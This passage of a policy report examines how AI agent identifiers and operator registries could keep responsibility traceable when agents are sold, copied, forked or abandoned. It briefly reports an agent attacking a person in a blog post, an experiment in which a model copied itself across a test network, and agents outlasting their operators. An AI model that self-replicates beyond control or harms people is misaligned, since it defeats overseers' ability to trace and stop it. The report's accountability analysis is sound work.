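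Herbosch's view works well for an ordinary sale between two businesses. Discrimination law applies to the recruiter whatever tool it uses to rank people. Contract law can deal with a shop that lied about its product, and courts have long experience with companies that sell their assets to avoid their debts. A special law for second-hand agents would add little here and might suggest that the ordinary rules don't apply.

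Rossini's view is stronger when an agent leaks, a thief takes it or an anonymous user modifies an open-weight model. The person most at fault may be impossible to find or have no money. The developer is then the only realistic defendant, and the injured person has to persuade a court that a stranger's choices were a foreseeable result of the developer's carelessness. In the old cases about car keys, judges reached opposite conclusions on much simpler facts.

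Strict liability for developers would make those claims easier, but it would also make developers pay for harm from changes they could not prevent. A company that rents out a closed model could raise its prices, buy insurance and refuse risky customers, while the publisher of a free model could do little except stop publishing. The EU's approach seems fairer because it moves liability to whoever makes a substantial modification but keeps the original manufacturer liable for as long as it has control.

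Making the modifier liable may leave victims unpaid if the modifier is anonymous or bankrupt. The directive permits compensation schemes that could help in those cases, but a government would first have to decide who should fund them. Charging every developer would make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones, and a government could charge operators only if it knew who they were.

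## Can an agent identifier survive a change of owner?

An agent identifier is a unique label for a particular AI agent, with links to information about the agent and to someone who answers for it. It would work like a car's number plate, which a witness to an accident can note and the issuing authority can use to look up who is responsible for the car. A number plate stays useful when a car changes hands because somebody reports the sale, but the people designing agent identifiers have given much less attention to sales.

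### What an identifier refers to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which can be any useful facts about the instance. The shop's agent might use the identifier parcelbot-2:0417, where "parcelbot-2" stands for the system and "0417" for one conversation. The paper tentatively suggests including a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or were created by it as attributes.

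The links are meant for cases like a phone scam in which the scammer's agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies and has them call people. If the phone company records each calling agent's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Police could often trace the callers' internet addresses instead, and the proposal concedes that IDs might only save time in this case.

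An ID also works across services. If an agent spams discussion forums, each forum can block its access key, but the agent can move on to the next one. If all the forums report the same ID, the company hosting the agent can shut it down.

That hosting company would also issue the ID. (Chan and colleagues call it the deployer, a term the EU AI Act uses differently.) A business that runs its own agent, as the shop does, has no hosting company to issue one. Chan and colleagues leave the details of that case to future work, but suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites.

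A payment service that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, which ordinary web encryption protects against. It also needs to know who issued the ID, which a digital signature can show. Only the holder of a secret number, called a private key, can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Finally, the ID must belong to the agent that presents it. A criminal could copy somebody else's genuine ID, so the issuer would bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's own messages.

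A service still has to decide whether it trusts an ID's issuer, and a correctly signed ID can contain outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the model.

This design doesn't suit a sale well. The shop is selling the system behind thousands of conversations, so the ID of any one conversation is of little use to the buyer. The system half of the identifier changes when the underlying model changes, but the recruiter rewrote only the instructions, so its agent could keep the label parcelbot-2 while ranking nurses.

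### A registry that knows the name

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a newer scheme that starts from the responsible person. It came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to a legal person and gives it a pseudonymous identifier. Other parties see the identifier but not the person's name, and can ask the registry to trace the agent if necessary.

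The full term is "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user, so two services can't easily match their records. This protects privacy, but forums couldn't spot a misbehaving agent by comparing IDs, which the 2024 proposal would allow, and only the registry could connect their complaints.

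The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which should include the models it uses and the tests they have been through, the company that supplies it, its principal, and what the principal has authorised it to do. Identity checks are optional and depend on the risk. A job board might ignore identity when the recruiter's agent reads public listings, confirm that an identifier exists before letting it contact candidates, and ask for the principal's name before letting it download a thousand CVs. A neutral third party can keep the most sensitive data in escrow and release it through due legal process if the agent causes harm.

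Hadfield and colleagues define the principal as the "ultimate legal person" on whose behalf the agent acts. If the recruiter uses the agent to rank candidates for a hospital, the principal seems to be the hospital, although only the recruiter can stop the agent. A registry would be more useful to an injured person if it listed both.

They want identifiers to work for agents that people copy, split or merge, and for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't set out a procedure for selling an agent.

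### Recording a sale

Suppose the sale of the shop's agent takes effect at noon on 1 March. A complete procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The shop signs a statement that it is transferring the agent to the recruiter.
2. The recruiter signs to accept. Otherwise a company could get rid of a troublesome agent by assigning it to a stranger.
3. The registry checks the signatures and the recruiter's identity, and records the time of the transfer.
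4. The registry cancels the shop's credentials for the agent. The payment service and the e-mail provider must cancel theirs separately, because the registry has no control over them.
5. The recruiter shows which model and instructions the agent now uses, and receives new credentials.
6. The registry keeps both companies' names, with dates.

A customer complaining about a 27 February refund would then reach the shop, and an applicant the agent ranked on 2 March would reach the recruiter.

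Three current designs include parts of this procedure. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes an open system for registering and finding agents, and version 1.1, from November, has a short section on ownership transfer. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a single worldwide registry of permanent identifiers. Its latest version, dated 27 October, is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards but has not endorsed the proposal. The third, ERC-8004, is a standard for agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). Under the standard, each agent is a token of the kind people use to trade digital art, and whoever owns the token owns the agent.

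| Step | Xu's OpenAgenet | Drake's registry | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller authorises | The former controller must authorise the transfer | A key already on the record must sign the change | The token's owner transfers it |
| Buyer confirms | The new controller must confirm | The new key must pass enrolment, but nobody has to declare a new owner | An ordinary token transfer doesn't need the recipient's signature |
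| Somebody checks | The central platform or a governance process verifies the transfer | A registrar checks the new key, and the registry checks the old key's signature | Software on the blockchain checks the seller's right to transfer |
| Old access ends | Control passes when the transfer takes effect; maintenance rights need their own terms for revocation | One operation can add the new key and permanently disable the old one | The registry clears the agent's wallet address |
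| The record keeps | The former controller's authorisation and the new one's confirmation | The history of keys, without operators' contact details | Blockchain addresses, which need not identify anyone |

OpenAgenet comes closest to the full procedure. Until the transfer is complete, the shop keeps control of the agent's entry, and the recruiter can't take it over just by registering the same identifier again. If the shop had lost its private key, the recruiter would have to go through a recovery process that others can audit.

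The rule about maintenance rights is useful because sellers often stay involved. If the shop's developers agree to maintain the agent for another three months, the record should show what they can access and when that access ends.

News of a transfer also takes time to spread. OpenAgenet's search services keep their own copies of the register and may return an old entry until those copies are updated. In a local test with 5,000 entries, the central platform had them all after about 16 seconds and the search service after about 24. The delay is short, but an agent can make many payments in that time. The recorded time of transfer should therefore decide who is responsible, even if somebody looked up the agent a moment later and found the old owner.

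On Ethereum, clearing the wallet address stops the register from listing the shop's wallet as the agent's after the sale. According to RNWY, a company that offers services for such agents, the new owner has to verify a wallet again. The old wallet still works, though, and the shop can spend whatever is in it.

### Should the identifier outlive the sale?

If an agent keeps its identifier after a sale, people who dealt with it before can still find its record, but the buyer also gets its reputation. If the identifier ends at the sale, the buyer has to build trust from scratch, but someone the agent harmed earlier may be unable to trace it using the old identifier.

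Drake makes agent identifiers permanent. Nobody can delete an identifier, cancel it as a punishment or reassign it to another agent, and it stays the same when the operator changes. Drake considers domain names unsuitable as identities because they expire and pass to strangers, and criminals have exploited the residual trust in them. A permanent identifier doesn't expire, but its owner can still sell the keys, and the buyer can then use the identifier with everything that other people have recorded about it.

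The record may show when control last changed, but adding a backup device also updates that date. An outsider who saw a change on 1 March couldn't tell whether the shop had sold its agent or added a backup device.

ERC-8004 makes the sale of a reputation particularly easy. Monad, another blockchain that supports the standard, describes an agent's identity as persistent and transferable and its feedback as immutable. If the shop's agent had a thousand good reviews for finding lost parcels, the recruiter would get the token those reviews refer to and could show the reviews to a hospital. Some of the reviews might also be fake. Alchemy, which sells tools for blockchain developers, notes that any address can rate any agent, so a seller could open several addresses and praise its own agent before the sale.

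Chan and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to lend an ID, because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. A seller won't use the ID again, so it has less reason to worry. This weakens one of the natural protections against misuse when an ID is sold to a stranger.

If a change of owner ended the identifier, an operator whose agent had caused a series of complaints could "sell" the agent to a new company he also owned and start again with a clean record. The complaints would still be in the database, but a customer who looked up the new identifier wouldn't see them.

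Aviation avoids much of this problem by using two labels. An aircraft that moves to another country normally gets a new registration but keeps its manufacturer's serial number. Agents could work similarly. The recruiter would get a new identifier with no reviews, permanently linked to the shop's old one. Chan and colleagues propose such links between a fine-tuned system and the original.

This arrangement keeps the agent's record available without carrying over the trust it earned under its previous owner. Anyone who followed the link could still see old incidents, some of which would be relevant to the new job. The recruiter's applicants would have reason to care if the agent had leaked customers' addresses, but they could learn almost nothing from how quickly it found parcels. A buyer that kept the agent doing the same work could fairly ask people to give the old reviews more weight, though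 people should still know that the staff who supervised it have changed.

### Checking the agent again

Putting a new owner's name on the record doesn't show that the agent is still the one somebody tested. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff contributed to guidance that followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It recommends credentials that are narrow in scope, that expire after a set time and that the agent itself can't pass on. When an agent or its underlying model changes, for example through fine-tuning, the guidance also calls for re-attestation, which means proving the facts behind a credential again.

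The restriction on passing on credentials applies to what the agent itself does. The shop's agent shouldn't be able to give its payment permission to another agent that offers to help with refunds, but the restriction doesn't stop the shop from selling the agent and its keys. Under the guidance, organisations should decide whether credentials expire, transfer or need fresh approval when an agent outlasts the session in which a user authorised it.

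Under the guidance, model developers should announce material changes to a model. This works when the developer of a closed model updates it. But the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know that the shop fine-tuned it, so only the shop can report the change. After the sale, that responsibility has to pass to the recruiter.

A hash, a short code calculated from a file, could help with the check because changing even one of a model's weights produces a different code. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity for agents that includes the model's hash and separate entries for fine-tuning and configuration. Fine-tuning would change the model's hash but new instructions wouldn't, so a registry that checked only the model would miss the recruiter's change from parcels to job applicants. To catch that change, the configuration entry would need to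 cover the instructions too.

They also suggest comparing an agent's behaviour over time with what its operator has declared. In their example, an agent whose operator promises answers within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which may mean that somebody has swapped the model. A busy server could cause the same delay, so this kind of evidence is better as a reason to investigate than as proof.

Short-lived credentials don't guarantee that anyone repeats these checks. Drake suggests access tokens that last about five minutes, which limits the damage if a thief copies one. But an agent can get another token by proving that it holds the same key, so renewal would not reveal that the key now belongs to a recruiter. To detect that change, the registry would need to ask periodically who operates the agent, and let its identifier lapse if nobody answers.

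### Copies and forks

Suppose the shop promises to delete the agent but keeps a copy. The shop's copy and the recruiter's have the same weights and therefore the same model hash. Ramil and colleagues accept that a hash shows only that two agents come from the same release, and rely on private keys to tell them apart. After the registry cancels the shop's key, the shop's copy can't produce valid signatures for the recruiter's agent.

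Keys in special hardware offer more protection because they are hard to copy. At the two strongest levels of Drake's scheme, an agent proves its identity with a chip in a particular computer or a physical security token. After handing over the token, the shop could still have the weights but would be unlikely to have a copy of the key. If it kept the token, it could go on signing as the agent until the key was disabled. A buyer that doesn't receive the token therefore needs the shop to sign a change that adds the buyer's key and disables the old one.

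A signature can't prevent the shop from running its copy without an ID or registering it as a new agent. If the copy later leaks somebody's address, its new identifier would correctly lead to the shop. The connection with the recruiter's agent might still matter, because both could have the same fault. Drake's record has no field for an agent's parent, so somebody else would have to keep track of the connection.

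A fork is a copy that develops separately. The recruiter might split its agent into one version for nurses and another for drivers, with different memories and later different models. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, linked to their common ancestor. OpenAgenet rejects conflicting versions of an entry under the same identifier, so the second version would need its own registration. Either approach stops the recruiter from answering a complaint about the nursing version with test results for the driver version.

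These links depend on somebody noticing the split. A user can avoid a link by copying the contents of an old conversation into a new one. Chan and colleagues suggest that a hosting company could look for similarities between a user's conversations, but think such an invasive check may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. No hosting company could run this check on the shop's own server.

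### Old keys and agents that never enrol

A dishonest sale could be much simpler. The shop gives the recruiter its private key along with the files, and neither tells the registry. Every signature is still valid, and the registry still lists the shop.

This is difficult to fix because a private key, like an API key, doesn't show who is using it. Drake doesn't treat a change in who controls a credential as a failure of the identity system. That fits the draft's aim of tracking the agent, but it directs an injured person to the wrong company. On Ethereum, too, a seller could hand over the key that controls the token without recording a transfer on the blockchain.

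The best protection may be the seller's own interest in reporting the sale. As long as the register names the shop, complaints and lawyers' letters about the ranking agent will go to the shop. The shop would have an even stronger reason to report the sale if the registered operator were presumed responsible until it did so. This won't help if the shop has closed down, or if the buyer paid extra to keep the shop's name on the register.

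Hardware can make it less convenient to sell an agent's identity secretly. Drake lets an owner permanently lock an identity to one device, so nobody can add or replace a key afterward. The buyer would then need the device itself. Cloud companies can similarly restrict a credential to the environment where it was issued, so that a copied key doesn't work on the buyer's server, but a buyer who takes over the seller's cloud account gets around that restriction.

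None of the designs can identify an operator who never enrols. The operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post could have published the same post without an identifier, because nothing the operator used required one.

Services can encourage the use of IDs by giving better access to agents that have one. Chan and colleagues recommend starting where agents can do the most harm, such as large payments and contact with people. A phone company might let an agent make five calls a day without an ID and five hundred with one. Chan and colleagues would still let agents without an ID use services, partly because a strict requirement could lock out people who run their own agents. A determined scammer could accept the lower limit or find a careless phone company, which is one reason some people want laws requiring enrolment.

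### The surveillance objection

An identifier that helps victims find an operator can also help others track that operator. If a job applicant's own agent applies to 40 employers under the same permanent identifier, the employers could compare records and learn where else she has applied. Chan and colleagues compare this to how cookies track people across websites. They also warn that governments could force a company to reveal its users, and that services might use the extra information to rank people and unfairly refuse some.

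The risk grows if whoever issues identifiers must also certify that an agent is safe. To do that thoroughly, the issuer might want to read the agent's instructions and memory, which could reveal the applicant's illnesses or travel plans. In a country without independent courts, the government could easily use a register of everybody's agents to find its critics.

The main reply is selective disclosure, which would let the applicant's agent prove to each employer that a real person stands behind it without giving her name. With pairwise identifiers, each of the 40 employers would see a different label. If the agent did something harmful, a court could order the registry to identify her. Drake also separates the data, so the central registry holds no operator contact details and the system doesn't require a log of where an agent has used its identity.

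This reply answers the worry about employers better than the worry about governments. Somebody still has to keep the record linking the applicant to her agent, and requiring a court order protects her only if the court is independent. Once an official has her name, no technical measure can stop them from passing it on. Splitting the data among several organisations would at least force a hacker or an official to obtain it from more than one place.

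Secrecy can also obstruct a legitimate complaint. Hadfield and colleagues' scheme releases escrowed data when an agent has caused harm. But a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may need to know who ran the agent before she can collect the evidence. She shouldn't have to prove part of her case to learn whom to complain about.

One compromise is to require full identifiers only from businesses and public bodies. The recruiter has little reason to hide from the people it ranks, so its name could be public, while the applicant's agent could keep her name private. But Shambaugh's anonymous adversary seems to have been a private individual, and a complete exemption for personal agents would have protected that person. It seems better to let personal agents use pseudonyms that a court could trace to a real person, at least when the agents publish things or contact strangers.

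### What is in use

ERC-8004 is the furthest along of the three registry designs. Its contracts, the programs that run the registry on the blockchain, have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, and other blockchains have adopted them. One count that year found about 20,000 registered agents, though an agent can be registered without being active or having a known owner.

Drake runs a test version of a registrar that can enrol agents with hardware or software keys and replace their devices. The central registry can create and check records, but most of its other commands don't work yet, so the full procedure for passing an identity from one key to another is specified but not yet fully implemented. The draft expires on 30 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

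OpenAgenet has published code for registering, publishing and finding agents. Xu describes the transfer rules as a design requirement wherever the software cannot fully carry them out. The schemes from Chan and colleagues and from Hadfield and colleagues are proposals, although Hadfield and colleagues' scheme could begin with existing standards and without new laws.

Large companies already use narrower forms of identification. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that websites can tell them from an impostor's, and Google Cloud gives agents their own identities, which work only in approved environments. Neither system gives the public a record of an agent's previous owners.

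Without waiting for a registry, the shop and the recruiter could sign a dated statement of the transfer that lists the keys they have cancelled, and each keep a copy. A court could use the statement to work out who ran the agent on 2 March, but the applicant would first have to know that it exists.

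## Would registering operators make responsibility traceable?

With a public register, the rejected applicant could look up who runs the recruiter's agent without knowing that a sale contract exists. This works only if the register lists the right party and somebody updates it when the shop sells the agent.

### Agents, operators and owners

A government could require registration of the agent, its operator, or the people who own the operator. A single event often makes one of these registers wrong and leaves the others correct.

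| What happens | Register of agents and their purposes | Register of who operates each agent | Register of company owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sells the agent, which keeps its old job | Still correct | Wrong until somebody reports the sale | Still correct |
| An investor buys the whole shop | Still correct | Still correct | Wrong until somebody reports the sale |
| The shop gives the agent a new job | Wrong until somebody reports the change | Still correct | Still correct |
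| A thief copies the agent | No entry for the copy | No entry for the thief | Still correct |

A register can list an agent without naming anyone responsible for it. In a proposal for an internet standard, Morrison describes how an agent with no person or organisation behind it could pay to register itself and then earn money when others read its identity record. Someone harmed by the agent could find a valid entry for it and still have nobody to sue.

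Arbel and colleagues start from how a bank checks a company that wants to borrow money. The bank looks the company up in the state register, finds out who manages it, and contacts those people to confirm that the person asking for the loan has authority. An AI agent can present a signed credential, but the bank still needs a register to check the credential and trace who owns the company behind the agent.

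### What car and aircraft sellers have to report

In California, someone who sells a car has five days to notify the state of the sale, and the buyer has ten days to apply for registration. Once the seller has handed over the car and sent the notice, the state no longer treats the seller as the owner if the buyer parks illegally or hits somebody. A seller who neither sends the notice nor hands over a properly signed title may keep receiving the buyer's fines.

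Britain can fine a vehicle's seller up to £1,000 for failing to report the sale. Its register lists the vehicle's keeper, who is responsible for it from day to day but may not be its legal owner. The same distinction would be useful for AI agents. If a recruiter leased its agent from a finance company, an applicant would want the recruiter's name.

American aircraft rules put more pressure on the buyer. A registration certificate stops being valid when the aircraft changes owner. The seller has 21 days to return it with the sale recorded on the back, and the buyer has to apply for its own registration before flying.

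A register of agents could combine these rules. The shop would report the handover within a few days and remain answerable until it did. The recruiter would have to register before the agent ranked its first applicant. Reports from both companies would make it easier to notice a mistake or a lie by either one.

Car registers have two advantages that this one would lack. Someone who sells a car no longer has it, whereas the shop may still have a working copy of its agent. Cars also display their number plates in public, but the applicant can't look up the recruiter's agent if the rejection e-mail doesn't include its registration number. A registration law would therefore also need to make operators put the number on messages and decisions.

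### How accurate registers are

In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate. Registration certificates had no expiry date then, and many owners had moved, or sold or scrapped their aircraft, without reporting it. The agency began requiring owners to renew every three years, and has since lengthened the period to seven. An agent's model, job and operator can all change within a month, so its registration would need to expire much sooner.

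An up-to-date entry can also be false. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2020 that the aviation registry generally accepted applicants' statements about their identity and ownership without checking them.

Registers of company owners have had similar trouble. Since 2016 most British companies have had to name the people who control them, usually anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. When the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register in 2018, it found more than 4,000 listed people who were under two years old. That was a tiny share of the entries, but a simple automatic check would have caught them. In November 2025 Britain began requiring identity checks for people named on the register, but a criminal can still pay a real person to pose as the owner.

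In the United States, by contrast, the Treasury in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the country from a new duty to report their owners to the federal government. A register of American agent operators could therefore contain many correct company names with no easy way to find out who owns those companies.

### Two legal schemes for registering agents

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, standard registration also lists the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data the agent may use and how independently it acts. At the full level, the registrant also posts a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and accepts a procedure for resolving disputes.

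Registration would be voluntary, and Werbach proposes legal protection, including limited liability, as the incentive to register. Courts could remove the protection from people who abused it. He expects the records to help insurers price the risk, which would encourage more operators to register.

Once the shop sold its agent, a standard entry would be wrong about both the deployer and the function. The simplest remedy would be to suspend the legal protection until the recruiter corrected both, which would give the recruiter a reason to act. If there was a bond, its guarantor would also want to know about the change, having priced the risk of a customer-service agent rather than one that ranks people for jobs. Because liability is limited, though, the applicant might find the recruiter more easily but collect less from it, especially below the full level, where there is no bond.

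*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, is more explicit about sales. Its scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), ties each agent to an identified person or company from its creation. A founding document, which the paper compares to a birth certificate, records who created the agent and with what authority. A second document, the mandate, sets out what the agent may do, whom it must ask in doubtful cases and how to shut it down. Every change in ownership or control goes on a permanent public record. If the agent creates sub-agents, their entries are linked to its own, so the record survives even if a sub-agent runs for only a few seconds.

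The software that manages the agent's records would normally report the sale to the register. Like the identifier schemes, AULA could therefore miss a sale that both companies hid. The public part of the register also leaves out names, so an applicant could look up the agent's number and see that the agent had changed hands, but she would need another procedure to learn who had bought it.

The paper also points out that recording a sale and listing the recruiter as the owner doesn't by itself make the recruiter responsible for parts of the agent it can't control. If the bias came from the model's original training, the entry would identify the recruiter as the operator, but a court would still have to decide what the model's developer owes.

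AULA proposes that governments make registration a condition of doing business, as it is for companies and for vehicles on public roads. Under the proposal, a state could run the register or approve an independent one, but no AI company should control it. Nooriam, the company that developed the scheme's technical protocols, currently maintains them. Singapore is considering whether it needs a national registry of agents, and a draft law in Vietnam would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner or lawful manager.

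### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, under which the FTC would register the operators of certain consumer agents. The draft covers agents that a user has authorised to shop, post or manage accounts on a platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Each platform would have to provide a special connection for these agents, and operators would have to register before their agents used it. A person who runs an agent only for themselves would have to register too.

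The recruiter's agent falls outside these rules because it works for a business. They would apply to an applicant's own agent if it searched for jobs on a large recruitment site.

The June draft has no procedure for selling an agent, although the bill's full title contains the word "transfer". It does not require anyone to tell the FTC about a sale, and it does not specify whether a registration can pass to the buyer. Under the draft's general rules, a buyer would still need its own registration before the agents it acquired could use a platform. An agent also may not transfer a user's authority to another entity unless the user has expressly and specifically agreed and the recipient accepts the same duties.

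If a company sold its shopping agents to a rival, the rival would therefore probably need permission from every user. Users of QuickLens had much less protection when the extension's new owner sent them harmful code in a routine update. The company might argue that the clause covers agents delegating tasks to one another, not the sale of a business. An investor who bought the whole company could more easily argue that no new permission was needed, because the same legal entity would still hold the authority users had granted.

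The FTC could let operators register by certifying their own compliance, and the agency or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Warner's office calls the list a registry "for trusted AI agents" (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Users could easily take that to mean that someone had already tested the agents.

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee, where it is pending, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it. The firm's analysis of the July version mentions no rule on sales. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when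 an agent exceeds its authority.

### The EU database

The EU AI Act already provides for a database of high-risk systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that providers must register themselves and their systems in it before putting the systems on the market or into service. A provider must do this even if it thinks its system is exempt from the high-risk rules despite having a use listed in Annex III. The requirements for recruitment systems don't apply until December 2027, so the database is unlikely to be close to complete before then.

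The database would lead an applicant to the recruiter, as the agent's provider. If the recruiter then sold the agent to another agency that used it unchanged, the recruiter's entry would remain correct, and the new agency, as a private deployer, generally wouldn't have to register. An applicant ranked by the new agency would find the name of a company that no longer ran the agent.

### Selling the company that holds the agent

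Suppose the shop moves its agent into a new company, Parcelbot Ltd, which registers as the operator. The recruiter then buys all the shares in Parcelbot. The agent keeps the same operator, keys and registration number, so there may be nothing to report. The recruiter can replace the staff and rewrite the instructions the same afternoon.

Parcelbot still owes whatever it owed before the sale, and somebody seeking compensation can use the register to find the right defendant, although the new owners could empty the company's bank account before anyone sued. The greater danger is to people who rely on the agent's record. A hospital that checks the register would see the same operator throughout, with years of good conduct, and wouldn't know that everybody responsible for that conduct had left.

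Rich buyers of British homes have used the same method. They often bought the foreign company that owned the house, so the land register never showed a new owner. Since 2022, foreign companies that own British land have had to name the people who control them in a separate register and update that information every year. Companies that don't comply have difficulty selling or mortgaging the land.

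A register of agent operators could require a new filing when somebody gains control of an operator. New York's disclosure rules for frontier developers already treat a change in the main shareholders as a reason to file again. The threshold should be high, because shares in large companies are traded constantly without affecting who runs their agents. A purchase of shares carrying more than half the votes would be a sensible trigger, though it would miss a buyer who gained control through a private agreement.

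### Companies run by AI

Some governments are considering companies that AI agents would manage. Hadfield and colleagues describe a bill from Argentina's president, Javier Milei, that was before the country's Congress in late August 2026. A proposal introduced in Delaware in July would create a legal form called an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

Descriptions of the Argentine plan differ on whether agents could own companies or only run them. Hadfield and colleagues compare it to a company that people create and own but only agents operate. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describe Milei as proposing that agents could own their companies as well as manage them. An injured person could at least find out who profits from the business if its owners were human, but if an agent owned it, the register might lead from one piece of software to another.

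Even if a company with no human staff had human owners, they could very easily transfer its agents by selling their shares. A conventional business usually has employees who notice a takeover and may object to what the new owners want. Without them, the company could change hands overnight while its agents kept operating under the same name.

Supporters say that giving agents this legal form would let customers sue the company for breaking a contract and let a bank check its registration. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge those benefits but doubt that accountability requires legal personhood for agents, since courts can already hold people and ordinary companies responsible. They also warn that people could evade liability by shifting it to an agent. Requiring each company to hold enough money or insurance to pay likely claims would reduce that risk but would not reveal who controlled the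 company.

If a company owned an agent and the company's human owner died, the shares would at least pass to somebody under ordinary inheritance law, even if that person had never heard of the agent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* notes that property law can also reassign abandoned property whose owner can't be traced. In England, anything a dissolved company still owns, which could include a running agent, generally passes to the Crown, which can refuse it.

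### Agents that nobody in the company remembers

An agent can stay within one company and still lose its operator in practice. Suppose a shop employee builds an agent to ask suppliers for lower prices, then leaves for another job. The agent still has her access key and still e-mails the suppliers every Monday. The shop is legally the operator, but nobody there knows how to stop the agent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes agents that outlast the person who instructed them among its examples of lost control.

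Surveys suggest that companies adopted agents faster than they set up ways to manage them. In a 2025 survey commissioned by SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, 82 per cent of organisations reported using AI agents and 44 per cent had policies for securing them. In a survey the same year by Okta, which sells similar software, 91 per cent of executives reported using agents, but only 10 per cent had a well-developed plan for managing the identities of software such as agents. Both companies benefit from making the problem look large, and the figures are old for a technology that changes so fast. The surveys also don't show how many agents had been abandoned, and a company without a complete list of its agents could only guess.

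An internal register could require a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date for every agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for each consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. A committee or job title wouldn't be enough. Someone must also have the power to stop the agent, and the company should either have tested the stop or admit it hasn't.

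AULA's mandate could supply the stated purpose, and the scheme can require an agent to contact its operator's control system at set intervals. If the company stopped running that system, the missed contact would indicate a problem. Some commercial software already enforces a kind of expiry. Idira, an identity product that the security company Palo Alto Networks launched in May 2026, keeps an inventory of agents and withdraws each one's credentials when its task ends.

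The owner of a long-running agent could renew its registry entry every three months, for example, after checking that the agent still did its stated job. If the owner left the company, a manager would have to choose a successor before the owner's last day. Without a successor, the agent would first lose its power to spend money or contact people, and later all its access. Access would be removed in stages because stopping everything at once could also cause harm, for instance if customers were waiting for refunds.

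People will be tempted to renew entries without checking them. Asking the owner to report what the agent did recently would make this a little harder. A junior employee may also become the named owner of a system that only senior managers can change. Rosenbacke and colleagues intend the name to keep responsibility for a decision from getting lost in a committee, without making one person take the blame for a whole institution's failure. The named owner therefore needs the authority to switch the agent off.

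Such a list would also help in a sale. The shop could go through it with the recruiter, cancel the keys that weren't part of the deal, and find forgotten copies before promising that none existed.

### Can platforms refuse unregistered agents?

The most obvious objection to registration is that criminals won't do it. Cowen and Pearson concede that a registry would mostly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". They propose reaching some of the others through businesses that agents need, such as cloud and payment companies, which could become liable for dealing with an unregistered agent. They borrow a comparison with shipping, where a vessel that can't show a registration is presumed unlawful and ports may turn it away.

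In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel defends registration by comparing it to the identity checks banks must run on their customers. Some criminals still open accounts with false papers or shell companies, but few people conclude that banks should stop checking. He would judge a registry by whether it improves behaviour overall.

Businesses have begun building the necessary checks without a law. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* reports that in April 2026 the credit bureau Experian launched a service that links an agent to a verified consumer and continuously updates a score of the agent's behaviour. Cloudflare enforces the checks on web traffic, and Visa has a system that lets merchants verify agents. The payment company Nuvei has announced its own registry. Dyson, an adviser to another project, supports a voluntary registry in which owners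 would list their public-facing agents under .agent domain names.

These checks work best against an agent that has to buy something from a large company, and much less well against an open-weight model on somebody's own computer, paid for in cryptocurrency or running on stolen credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result doesn't show that the model could spread as well elsewhere. But an agent that spread this way wouldn't need a cloud account, so nobody could stop it by closing one. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that very strict payment rules could push agents towards less regulated financial systems.

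An agent could also pay a person to open an account for it, as Cowen and Pearson point out. The register would then name a real person who had no say in what the agent did. That person could at least be questioned, and people would have good reason to refuse such offers if the law made registered operators answer for their agents.

Private companies that are allowed to refuse agents may do so unfairly or in secret. Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. He thinks the government chose the wrong targets and should have acted openly through legislation. The same concern applies to a payment company that cuts off an agent because of a secret score. Warner's draft has better safeguards. A platform that rejects an agent on privacy or security grounds must explain why and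 allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and the operator can appeal to the FTC.

Registration also burdens small businesses proportionately more than large ones. A bank can assign staff to keep hundreds of entries current, but the people running a two-person shop have to find time to update their own. Self-certification reduces that burden but has the same weakness as the aircraft registry, which accepted applicants' word. It would be fairer to let small operators register free with a name, a contact address and the agent's purpose, and to require bonds and outside checks only for agents that move large sums or make serious decisions about people. Cowen and Pearson similarly argue that requiring agents to hold too much money would drive activity out of the regulated system.

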